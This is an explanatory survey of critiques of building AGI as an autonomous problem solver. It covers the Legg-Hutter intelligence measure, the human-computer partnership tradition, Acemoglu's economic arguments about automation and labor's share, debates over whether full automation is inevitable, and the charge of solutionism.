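# Critiques of AGI as an autonomous problem solver, and the partnership alternatives

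## What it means to build AI as an autonomous problem solver

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Several of the largest AI companies have made building it their stated goal, and some describe a system that would do this work on its own. Philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers have objected to that goal. Many of them accept capable machines but object to the idea that the machine's purpose is to let a person hand over a problem and later collect the answer.

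### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Under this definition, a system must work on its own and outperform people at most paid work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention autonomy. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe an "illusion of consensus" around the term, and OpenAI's two definitions support that description.

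DeepMind, now part of Google, started from a shorter formula. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled that the 2010 business plan was first to "solve intelligence" and then to "use it to solve everything else". By the first step he meant building AGI, and by "everything else" he meant the big questions of science and medicine. He wanted new tools to help the best scientists with those questions, a much more modest aim than the motto suggests. He now expects the second step to reach well beyond science.

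*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent document from the same company, leaves autonomy out. It uses AGI for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people across most such tasks, but the paper's definition is stricter. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

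### Intelligence as a score

The most exact account of what "solving intelligence" could mean predates DeepMind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company, developed it with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled psychologists' definitions of intelligence into a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it mathematically.

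In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. With biased coins a good player works out the bias from past rounds and changes the guess. The score of an agent is

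$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each possible action;
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the odds of the next observation and reward;
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
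- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the sum over all these environments, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of description, so an environment that takes ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. This scheme favors breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, has a high $V$ in chess and a very low one everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and picks the best of them nine times in ten.

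Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that this made a practical test hard to build, and looked for a workable substitute. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions.

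The critics, though, focus on the absence of other people from the formula. It has only an agent and its environment, $\mu$, so a colleague, a patient or a voter can enter only as one more feature of the environment that the agent must predict and act on to collect its reward. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, reply that the set of all computable tasks includes every computable cooperative task, so an agent with a top score would have to be good at cooperating. They add that in practice, where developers mostly test on static tasks, building a cooperative system will take deliberate effort.

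The reply is mathematically correct, but cooperation remains a means to the agent's reward. Whether the people on the other side also get what they want depends on who wrote the reward. The formula also doesn't measure autonomy. Legg and Hutter allow $\pi$ to be anything, even a human pushing buttons, so a person working with a machine could count as a single agent. That pair would get the same score whether the person made the decisions or only typed in the machine's.

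### Capability, generality and autonomy

OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI combines three properties that vary separately in real systems. Capability is how well a system does a task. Generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out its steps without human input or approval.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable and very narrow, but not autonomous. A biologist supplies a sequence, gets a structure back within seconds and decides what to do with it. A Waymo self-driving car is just as narrow but highly autonomous, since it drives through traffic without a human driver. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT was general but not autonomous. It could produce text on almost any subject, but only in response to a user's message. Claude 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was also general, and with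 the right software it could read a screen, move the cursor and click. This gave it some autonomy, though at first only for basic operations.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions for this reason, and they grade autonomy by degrees, modelled on the six levels engineers use for self-driving cars. AGI in the Charter's sense is highly capable, general and autonomous. Many critics would accept a capable, general machine with little autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), for example, argues that if anyone builds AGI, people should keep some control over it. The same paper cites the contrary view that AGI would inherently be fully autonomous. Much of the disagreement is about whether that view is right, because if it is, the compromise is impossible.

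In these arguments, an AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions toward a goal, usually by using software tools over many steps. Legg and Hutter use the word more broadly in their mathematics, for anything that produces actions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition. OpenAI stresses delegation ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Non-agentic AI, of which AlphaFold is a clear example, answers or predicts and is not trained to bring about outcomes in the world.

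Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation makes the person better at the task. Both terms describe the effect on the person, so the same program can do either. A translation system may replace a translator or speed one up, depending on who buys it and why. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider noticed an awkward case between the two in the large military and industrial control systems of the 1950s. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to human operators, so that "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped".

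### The partnership tradition

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) instead proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. Licklider's evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was a sample of one. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by hunting for information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He also conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain eventually, and that the partnership might be an interim of ten years or five hundred. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set no such limit. It defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. The engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect at a screen with a computer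 "clerk" that works out, for example, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart saw the computer as one means of augmentation alongside language, working methods and training, and thought they had to develop together. By 1968 his team was doing its daily work on a system of this kind, according to *Historic Firsts*, a history on the Engelbart website.

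Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, oversimplifies a little by treating Licklider and Engelbart as the founders of rival schools, one building a teammate and the other a tool. Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in recognising patterns and judging what is relevant. Tong's account of a later figure, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, is more useful. Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales, so a design can be high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets exposure and focus automatically but lets the photographer decide what picture to take. If Shneiderman is right, keeping humans in control need not require weaker machines.

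### How far agents had come by December 2026

By December 2026, AI systems were already working as autonomous problem solvers. Genewein and colleagues give examples: AI systems had moved Bun, a software project of half a million lines, to another programming language in under two weeks; found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel; and produced hundreds of mathematics manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. They regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. The most ambitious runs are expensive, but they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed job falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues, a job that costs a billion dollars now will cost about a quarter of a million in six years. In a case like Bun, the AI has more autonomy over the steps than over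 the goal, since somebody had already decided that the code should be in another language. Ordinary users can be unsure how to work with agents. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

### Three objections, and what evidence can do for them

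The first objection is that a system that developers design and score to beat people at their work will tend to replace them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) traces this problem to researchers' convention of calling a problem solved once a machine working alone beats a human baseline. The paper calls this convention the "Replacement Paradigm" and warns that it may widen inequality and devalue human skill. The 2021 essay *How AI Fails Us* makes a related argument about the goals of the whole field.

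Other critics worry less about jobs than about human agency, which is people's capacity to form their own goals, make their own decisions and affect what happens. People can lose agency even if everyone stays employed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes tools that widen a person's options from tools that decide for them.

The remaining charge is solutionism, which means treating a contested social matter as a well-defined problem that technology can solve. The Legg-Hutter formula makes this mistake easy because every environment in it has a fixed reward, whereas in a dispute over housing or policing, people disagree about what the reward should be. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI can offer intelligent solutions to social problems only if people can contest and reject them.

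The companies do not accept that they are working against any of this. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), predicts that the technology "will give people more capability and agency", and wants democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, to settle the key decisions about it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the long-term human role as "deciding what is worth doing", which is close to the role Licklider gave people in 1960.

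Part of this disagreement is about predicted harms, which evidence can count for or against. Economists can check whether rivalry lowers wages. Experimenters can take AI away from people who rely on it and test whether they have lost skills. The record should show whether plans drawn up by experts alone fail more often than plans that the affected people helped write.

Other claims are about what is worth wanting. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who let an AGI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote, and who become "happy slaves". Even if they are happy and the AGI chooses well, the paper counts this as a loss, because a person who no longer determines which goals to pursue has given up something that comfort does not replace. A survey could measure how many people live like this and whether they regret it, but it could not establish whether contentment is enough. *How Much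 Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) objects on moral grounds that building a worker with a human-like psychology, able to suffer, would mean building a slave. Whether such a machine could suffer is at least partly a factual question, but whether it would be wrong to own one is a moral question.

Most critics make both kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph. One way to separate them is to ask whether the critic would drop the objection if the forecast proved wrong. Someone who opposes automation only because it will cut wages should drop it if wages rise, but higher wages wouldn't answer the objection that people should run their own affairs.

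## Rivalry with human workers: the argument of "How AI Fails Us"

Economists have developed the objection about jobs in the most detail, and Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) gave an influential early statement of it in *How AI Fails Us*. Its seven authors include the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. They argue that the laboratories' goal of matching human abilities threatens jobs and concentrates power in a few hands. The paper was published a year before ChatGPT, so its evidence about jobs comes from a time when AI had hardly affected anyone's job.

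### "Actually existing AI"

"How AI Fails Us" criticizes what it calls "actually existing AI", the vision that guides spending at the largest laboratories, rather than neural networks as such. The term is modeled on "actually existing socialism", which distinguishes socialist states as they were from the socialist ideal. The paper also declines to attack AGI, on the grounds that it is too poorly defined to oppose and that opposing it might make it look like a sensible aim.

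"How AI Fails Us" takes the vision it criticizes from three mission statements: OpenAI's Charter definition, DeepMind's "solve intelligence" motto, and "Human-level AI", the goal of Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory. The paper identifies human competition as one commitment in this vision, meaning that a machine is measured by whether it equals and then beats people. Another is autonomy. Here the paper stretches DeepMind's motto a little, because it assumes that the machine will "solve everything else" by itself, whereas DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis remembers wanting tools for scientists.

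"How AI Fails Us" argues that the remaining commitment, centralization, follows from how a laboratory shows that it has succeeded, without anyone having to intend it. If the test is what the machine can do alone, a machine that relies on thousands of outside contributors proves little, so the laboratory does better to put as many resources as it can "inside the box" and involve as few people as possible. The paper's example is the $1 billion that Microsoft, which employed some of its authors, invested through OpenAI in a single year to develop the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. The paper calculates that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had roughly the same ratio of investment to employees in 1975. It then rewrites OpenAI's mission as a promise of "universal central planning".

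"How AI Fails Us" links the concentration of capital to the pursuit of autonomous AI, but large models are expensive to train whether they are meant to be assistants or autonomous agents. The paper praises Copilot, a programming assistant, for working alongside a person, yet Copilot ran on a descendant of GPT-3. Building either kind of system can therefore concentrate capital. The paper's argument about decisions is stronger, because a system that acts without consulting many people carries out the judgment of whoever set it up.

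### Displaced tasks and new tasks

The paper's economic argument comes from a model that Acemoglu developed with Pascual Restrepo. Economists used to treat technology as one thing that made everybody more productive, and Acemoglu admits in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) that he did too for fifteen years. In the newer model, the economy is a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Technology causes displacement when it lets machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement when it creates new tasks that people do better than machines. The balance between the two changes labor's share, the part of national income paid to workers.

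In a hypothetical economy, ten tasks each earn a tenth of total income. People do seven and machines do three, so when income is 100, workers earn 70. Machines then take over two of the workers' tasks. Because the machines are somewhat cheaper, income rises to 110, but people now do only five tasks, so they earn 55. The economy has grown by a tenth while total pay has fallen by about a fifth. If two of the machines' old tasks later become obsolete and two new ones appear that suit people, workers again do seven of the ten tasks and earn 77, more than the original 70.

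Total pay $W$ is labor's share $s$ times income $Y$:

$$W = sY$$

When $s$ drops from 70 to 50 per cent, $Y$ has to grow by 40 per cent for workers as a group to earn as much as before. Only an extremely good machine could raise output that much. Acemoglu calls the mediocre kind "so-so automation", and self-checkout kiosks are an example. According to Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), it frightens him more than an AI that takes everyone's job, which would at least be hugely productive.

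Siddarth and colleagues give a reason to expect so-so automation from AI laboratories in particular. The laboratories are aiming for human-level performance, and near that level an employer can replace a person with a machine and gain very little. Machines far below human level at a task replace nobody, and those far above it, such as AlphaFold, mostly do things that people could not do well anyway. But a machine need not stay near human level for long. Genewein and colleagues already regard current models as superhuman in many respects, so the damaging period could be short, at least for work done on a computer.

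### The record on pay and productivity

According to figures used by Siddarth and colleagues, the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement through new tasks roughly cancelled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987. They put labor's share of income in the developed world at about 70 per cent in the middle of the century. After 1987, displacement sped up, new tasks came more slowly, and labor's share fell, with a faster decline after 2000. Productivity growth halved. They cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality over the period.

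Rapid automation ought to raise productivity, so these trends fit together only if much of the automation was so-so. The argument therefore relies heavily on that idea. "How AI Fails Us" also lists other changes in the same decades, including more powerful companies, weaker regulation and restrictive zoning, but it ranks the turn toward automation first. It acknowledges that this automation did not use today's AI tools, and traces it to a robotics tradition that grew out of an earlier generation of AI research. The history is good evidence that automation can outpace the creation of new tasks, but much weaker evidence that building AGI will make it do so.

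The size of the fall is also in dispute. In the July 2026 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen told Acemoglu that labor's share had fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent if pay in company shares is counted. Cowen also cited a study of France by Barany, Patel and Siegel that found no harm to labor's share from automation. Acemoglu, who did not know the study, replied that twenty or thirty papers besides his own find the effect within firms and industries, but that the matter is "more complicated" for whole economies. That is a substantial concession, since the 2021 argument is about whole economies. He was more confident about the other half of the model, saying that about 40 to 50 per cent of the work Americans now do is related to new tasks and that much of the postwar growth in wages came from them.

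### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by considering workers' bargaining power. Its title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is friendlier to human-like AI than Siddarth and colleagues are, and expects it to bring soaring productivity and more leisure. But he warns that workers can demand less as machines become closer substitutes for them, whereas a skilled person who is needed to work with the machine can still insist on a share of what the two produce. He calls this a trap because people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and then cannot vote themselves a share of the gains.

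Brynjolfsson also argues that building machines to imitate human workers limits the possible gains. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had built robots to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and all the clay pots they wanted, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then came from people doing things that nobody had done before. This argument applies to machines that only copy existing jobs, but it is weaker for machines that can invent, as AI systems already do in mathematics.

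### Digital plurality

As an alternative, Siddarth and colleagues propose "digital plurality". They call for many technologies that complement people, let the public help set goals, and build on one another. They don't name a single goal, because that would repeat the mistake they are criticising. Their fullest example is Taiwan, where the civic hacker group g0v built online platforms for finding agreement on public questions. One of its members, Audrey Tang, became the country's first digital minister. More than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have taken part in the platforms vTaiwan and Join, and thousands of citizens and businesses share readings from their own sensors, which together track the environment better than centralized sensors do. "How AI Fails Us" also cites Wikipedia, which by one estimate accounts for nearly half of the value of Google searches, on a budget several orders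 of magnitude smaller than Google's.

"How AI Fails Us" concedes that it has no overall measure of what these projects achieve, and says that current research programs do not try to measure it. The examples are also a strange answer to a falling labor share. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, and the site helped put paid encyclopedia writers out of business. In the task model, that looks more like displacement than reinstatement. Taiwan's platforms show that software can help the public make decisions, which is relevant to centralization but reveals little about who will earn a living.

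### The pro-worker proposal

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) deal with that gap more directly in the later *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skill more valuable by widening what workers can do. They sort innovations into five kinds: those that make workers better at their present tasks, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less expert people do an expert's work, or create new tasks. They argue that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because each of the other kinds can make somebody's skill less valuable.

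They illustrate the choice with aircraft mechanics, of whom the United States had 161,000 in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. One imaginary tool uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to show an untrained person which screw to turn, until robots can take over the last physical steps. Another takes a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, asks questions, recommends tests and generates practice cases. Both could keep the aircraft flying, but the first makes the mechanic's training worthless, while the second makes it more useful. They also argue that an automated system has to be right almost every time, whereas a tool that informs a person's judgment, such as a stethoscope, can be useful even if it is much less reliable.

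Acemoglu and two other economists argue that companies build the wrong kind of AI because of incentives, habit and an ideology that treats AGI as the highest goal of computer science. MIT Sloan quotes Acemoglu calling the AGI ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". The claim of a market failure is less settled than that phrase suggests. In the version of their paper for the Hamilton Project, a policy program at the Brookings Institution, the three economists write that these pressures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper they write that the pressures "may lead to underinvestment".

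The economist Joshua Gans disputes this point, arguing that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the capability will often make it worth less. Schools have the same effect. Universal literacy ended the premium that scribes could charge, and nobody calls it anti-worker. Gans would want to see what the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution, before governments favored one kind of AI over another. The comparison with schools is hard to answer, and it shows that a "pro-worker" policy may have to choose between workers. A tool that lets a nurse do some of a doctor's work is good for the nurse and for patients, and possibly bad for the doctor.

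Other critics doubt that anyone can steer AI at all. Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but their hiring and salaries then boomed. Smith asks how experts who could not foresee the effect of the last round of AI on jobs could design the next round to have a chosen effect. Acemoglu wants democratic institutions to do the steering. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he argues that anything half as important as AI is supposed to be cannot be left to experts. In the same exchange, Gans turns the charge of centralization against Acemoglu, objecting that his proposal to keep AI within safe domains for now "puts experimentation in the hands of the few".

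### Acemoglu's revised forecast

Acemoglu restated his case in July 2026 in the essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published in translation. In it he explains his estimate from two years earlier that AI would replace no more than 5 per cent of human work within ten years. He had judged that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 per cent of the work in the US economy. Because electricity and computers had spread slowly, he assumed that firms would automate about a quarter of that work within the decade, or 5 per cent of the total. He expected this to add about 1.5 per cent to GDP.

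He now admits that the models have improved much faster than he and many others expected. He still sees no gain in the productivity statistics and thinks that good applications are missing. Some support for this comes from programming, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. But Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reports him saying in the same month that 10 per cent job displacement within a decade is likely. Jobs and tasks are different units, so this is not strictly a doubling, but it is a large change for an economist known as a skeptic. He and more than 200 researchers and executives also foresaw both "major gains in living standards" and "large-scale job displacement" in a joint statement reported by Hemmadi (2026) in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*.

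Little of that displacement was visible by the end of the year. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Both figures are imprecise. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the layoff count misses those that quietly stop hiring. Still, a tenth of all jobs is around 16 million, so if Acemoglu's new forecast is right, nearly all of the loss is still to come.

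### Whether full automation is inevitable

All of these proposals assume that somebody can choose between AI agents that do whole jobs and tools that help people. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, call this a false choice in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminum on different continents in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day.

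Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can hold a technology back when something else does nearly the same job. Countries can restrict nuclear power because they have coal and gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They attribute one exception, human cloning, to its slow payoff. They think full automation, like nuclear weapons, has no close substitute. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect any country that rejected full automation to fall far behind. They also think people should welcome it, since it would bring medical cures and material abundance.

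The strongest part of this argument is the claim about substitutes, because it covers the cases of restraint as well as the failures. The evidence about simultaneous invention is weaker because it concerns when a technology appears, while Acemoglu's claim is about what people do with it afterwards. He told Cowen that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs and created many new tasks when they introduced robots, while American companies introduced robots without doing so. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a direct response to Mechanize, likewise rejects total determinism and defends "differential" development, advancing some technologies ahead of others.

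Competition also favors whatever is profitable under current rules. Conversable Economist (2026) cites the pro-worker paper's example of the US corporate tax code, which treats spending on machinery more favorably than spending on training workers. If Congress treated the two equally, some tools that now fail in the market would succeed. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, go further and describe technical problems that a collaborative AI would have to solve.

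None of this refutes the long-run version of the argument. In his July essay, Acemoglu reasons that AI must complement people as long as it cannot do every task in an occupation, but that reasoning weakens with each task AI learns. He told Fortune (2026) that huge gains from automation would need something close to AGI. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the wide gap between growth forecasts to disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. So far, economists have predicted the speed of AI progress less accurately than AI researchers have.

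But even if Barnett and colleagues are right about what is coming, their case for welcoming it is incomplete. In the economy with ten tasks, full automation leaves people with none, so labor's share and total pay are both zero, however large income becomes. People would live on what they own or on what governments give them. Barnett and colleagues do not explain how someone with no wage and no property would get the cures. Siddarth and colleagues do not find promises of later redistribution credible while the companies do so little about the balance of power now, and Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining makes that worry more serious.

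### Which findings would count

The unemployment rate is a poor test of this objection. In the task model, displaced workers can find other jobs and still earn a smaller share of income, so the objection could hold even with unemployment at 4 per cent. Labor's share of income and real wages are better measures, especially in the occupations and regions where companies use AI most. A falling labor share with flat productivity would strongly support "How AI Fails Us", because that is the pattern expected from so-so automation. If pay fell while productivity rose sharply, the diagnosis of so-so automation would be wrong, but the concern about who gets the income would remain.

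The objection depends as much on how many new tasks appear as on how many are lost. Even if AI automated a great deal, the objection would lose most of its force if new kinds of paid work appeared as fast as they did after 1945 and went to people both with and without degrees. It would also lose most of its force if total pay kept rising through a wave of automation because output grew fast enough to make up for workers' smaller share of it.

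Evidence about steering has to come from comparisons. Suppose two countries adopt the same models, but one taxes labor and machinery alike or gives workers a say in how employers use the models. If wages and job content then differ between the two countries, as job content seems to have done in the car industry, Acemoglu is right that there is a choice. If the firms that keep people involved in the work lose to competitors in both countries, Barnett and colleagues are right about competition, and the policy question becomes who owns the machines.

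## General intelligence as the wrong goal: solutionism and the record of autonomous research

Siddarth and colleagues chose not to attack AGI because they thought it was too poorly defined, which is the very reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do attack it. In a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin and fifteen other researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies argue that the field should stop treating AGI as the single goal that guides everyone's work. Their complaint overlaps with the older charge of solutionism. Both criticisms were mostly about the future until 2026, when AI systems answered several famous open questions in mathematics and did less well at other kinds of research.

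### Six traps

The paper describes six "traps", habits that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all of them worse. Several come from vagueness. In the "illusion of consensus", people use a word as if they agreed on its meaning. Researchers who study fairness or privacy know that their terms are contested, and arguing over definitions reveals their conflicting values, whereas journalists and researchers often repeat claims about AGI as though everyone knew what it was. "Supercharging bad science" occurs when researchers use vague terms in their experiments. One 2022 paper took a model's ability to link objects in a picture with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this resembled the human faculty. "Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create work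 later. A developer who promises a general system can put off saying what it is for, but this makes the system hard to test. Engineers can test a bridge under its normal load because they know what that load is, while nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a machine meant to do everything.

The remaining traps concern values and who gets to set them. "Presuming value-neutrality" means presenting a goal as purely technical when it contains a judgment about what is desirable. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a formula whose weights determine which abilities count for more. In a "goal lottery", people adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, though it has little merit of its own. For example, researchers pursue top scores on popular benchmarks for money and prestige, even when those scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in real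 use. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving most of the people affected by a goal out of the choice. Press reports from December 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The two companies settled this definition between themselves, and it is very different from the public one in OpenAI's Charter.

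Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them, including users, data annotators and experts from other fields. In practice this could mean spreading computing power over several research programs instead of putting most of it into AGI. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's sixteen authors, gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* She once worked at an assistive technology company, where the goal was to assist people and the team had to analyze what the technology did for them. She thinks the pursuit of AGI pushes such analysis aside.

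Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. Their example is a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, who grade progress toward AGI in levels and are open about where existing definitions disagree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that this helps with some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids them all. They still reject AGI as a goal, arguing that its supporters usually want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many visions. They also think the word has a cultural pull that careful definitions cannot remove. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings".

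That substitute falls into the first trap, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. OpenAI claims the same goal in *Built for broad benefit*. The paper also gives little support for its claim that AGI aggravates the problems in its section on bad science. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that all of these problems exist independently of AGI, and the paper does not compare, for example, laboratories that pursue AGI with laboratories that don't. AlphaFold had a very specific goal, yet it came from a company founded to build AGI.

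Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also want to retire AGI, but they keep the ideal of a machine that outdoes people. The group includes Yann LeCun, whose goal of "Human-level AI" was among the mission statements that Siddarth and colleagues criticized. The paper argues that human intelligence was never general, since even Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player of his time, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. It also argues that because energy and computing power are limited, a system that concentrates on some tasks should outperform one that attempts all of them. It therefore proposes that developers build systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at anything important. Hassabis has replied that the brain is general in the sense that, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything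 computable. The case for specialization also became harder to make in 2026, when a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, found one of the year's best-known mathematical results. Another difficulty is that the proposal leaves open who decides what is important.

### Problems with no agreed statement

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the term "solutionism" in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, complaining that technologists decide what the problem is before anyone has investigated it. One of his examples is BinCam, a kitchen bin that photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook so that others could judge their recycling. Its design assumed that waste is a matter of household habits rather than packaging, and that shame is an acceptable remedy. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had made the underlying point in 1973,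 when they called planning problems "wicked" because nobody can state them definitively, unlike "tame" problems such as an equation or a chess puzzle.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was tame in this sense, although it resisted mathematicians for more than eighty years. It concerns a map $F$ that takes a point with $n$ coordinates to another such point, where each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones. The conjecture was that

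$$\det\left(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\right) = c \neq 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F \text{ has a polynomial inverse}$$

The determinant on the left measures how much $F$ stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number $c$ everywhere, then according to the conjecture another polynomial map undoes $F$. To refute this, a mathematician needs just one such $F$ that sends two different points to the same place. Anybody can check the counterexample by computing the determinant and plugging in the two points, so even people who hoped the conjecture was true have to accept the result.

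Suppose a city council asks a machine to solve its housing problem. A thousand new flats in a quiet district might lower rents by 5 per cent, reduce the value of nearby houses by about as much, and bring in families who now live elsewhere and have no vote in the city. A good model could forecast all of this, but it could not determine whether the result is an improvement until somebody decided how to weigh tenants' rents against owners' savings, and whether to count the families outside the city at all. Residents disagree about both questions. If the machine returns a single best plan, it or its developers have made those choices.

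Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen, made the political version of this point to Hendrix: "If you solve democracy, you ultimately end democracy." He compared democracy to a term paper, which is worth writing because the student has to think. In his view, a machine could produce a policy without the debate that makes it democratic, just as it can produce a term paper without the student having to think.

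The objection has limits, since most social disputes are partly factual. If half the council opposes the flats because it believes that new buildings push rents up, a reliable forecast could settle that part of the dispute. Arguing also has a downside, because nobody builds anything in the meantime, which suits the current owners. The critics' objection still applies to disagreement that would remain even with good forecasts, and the amount will vary between disputes.

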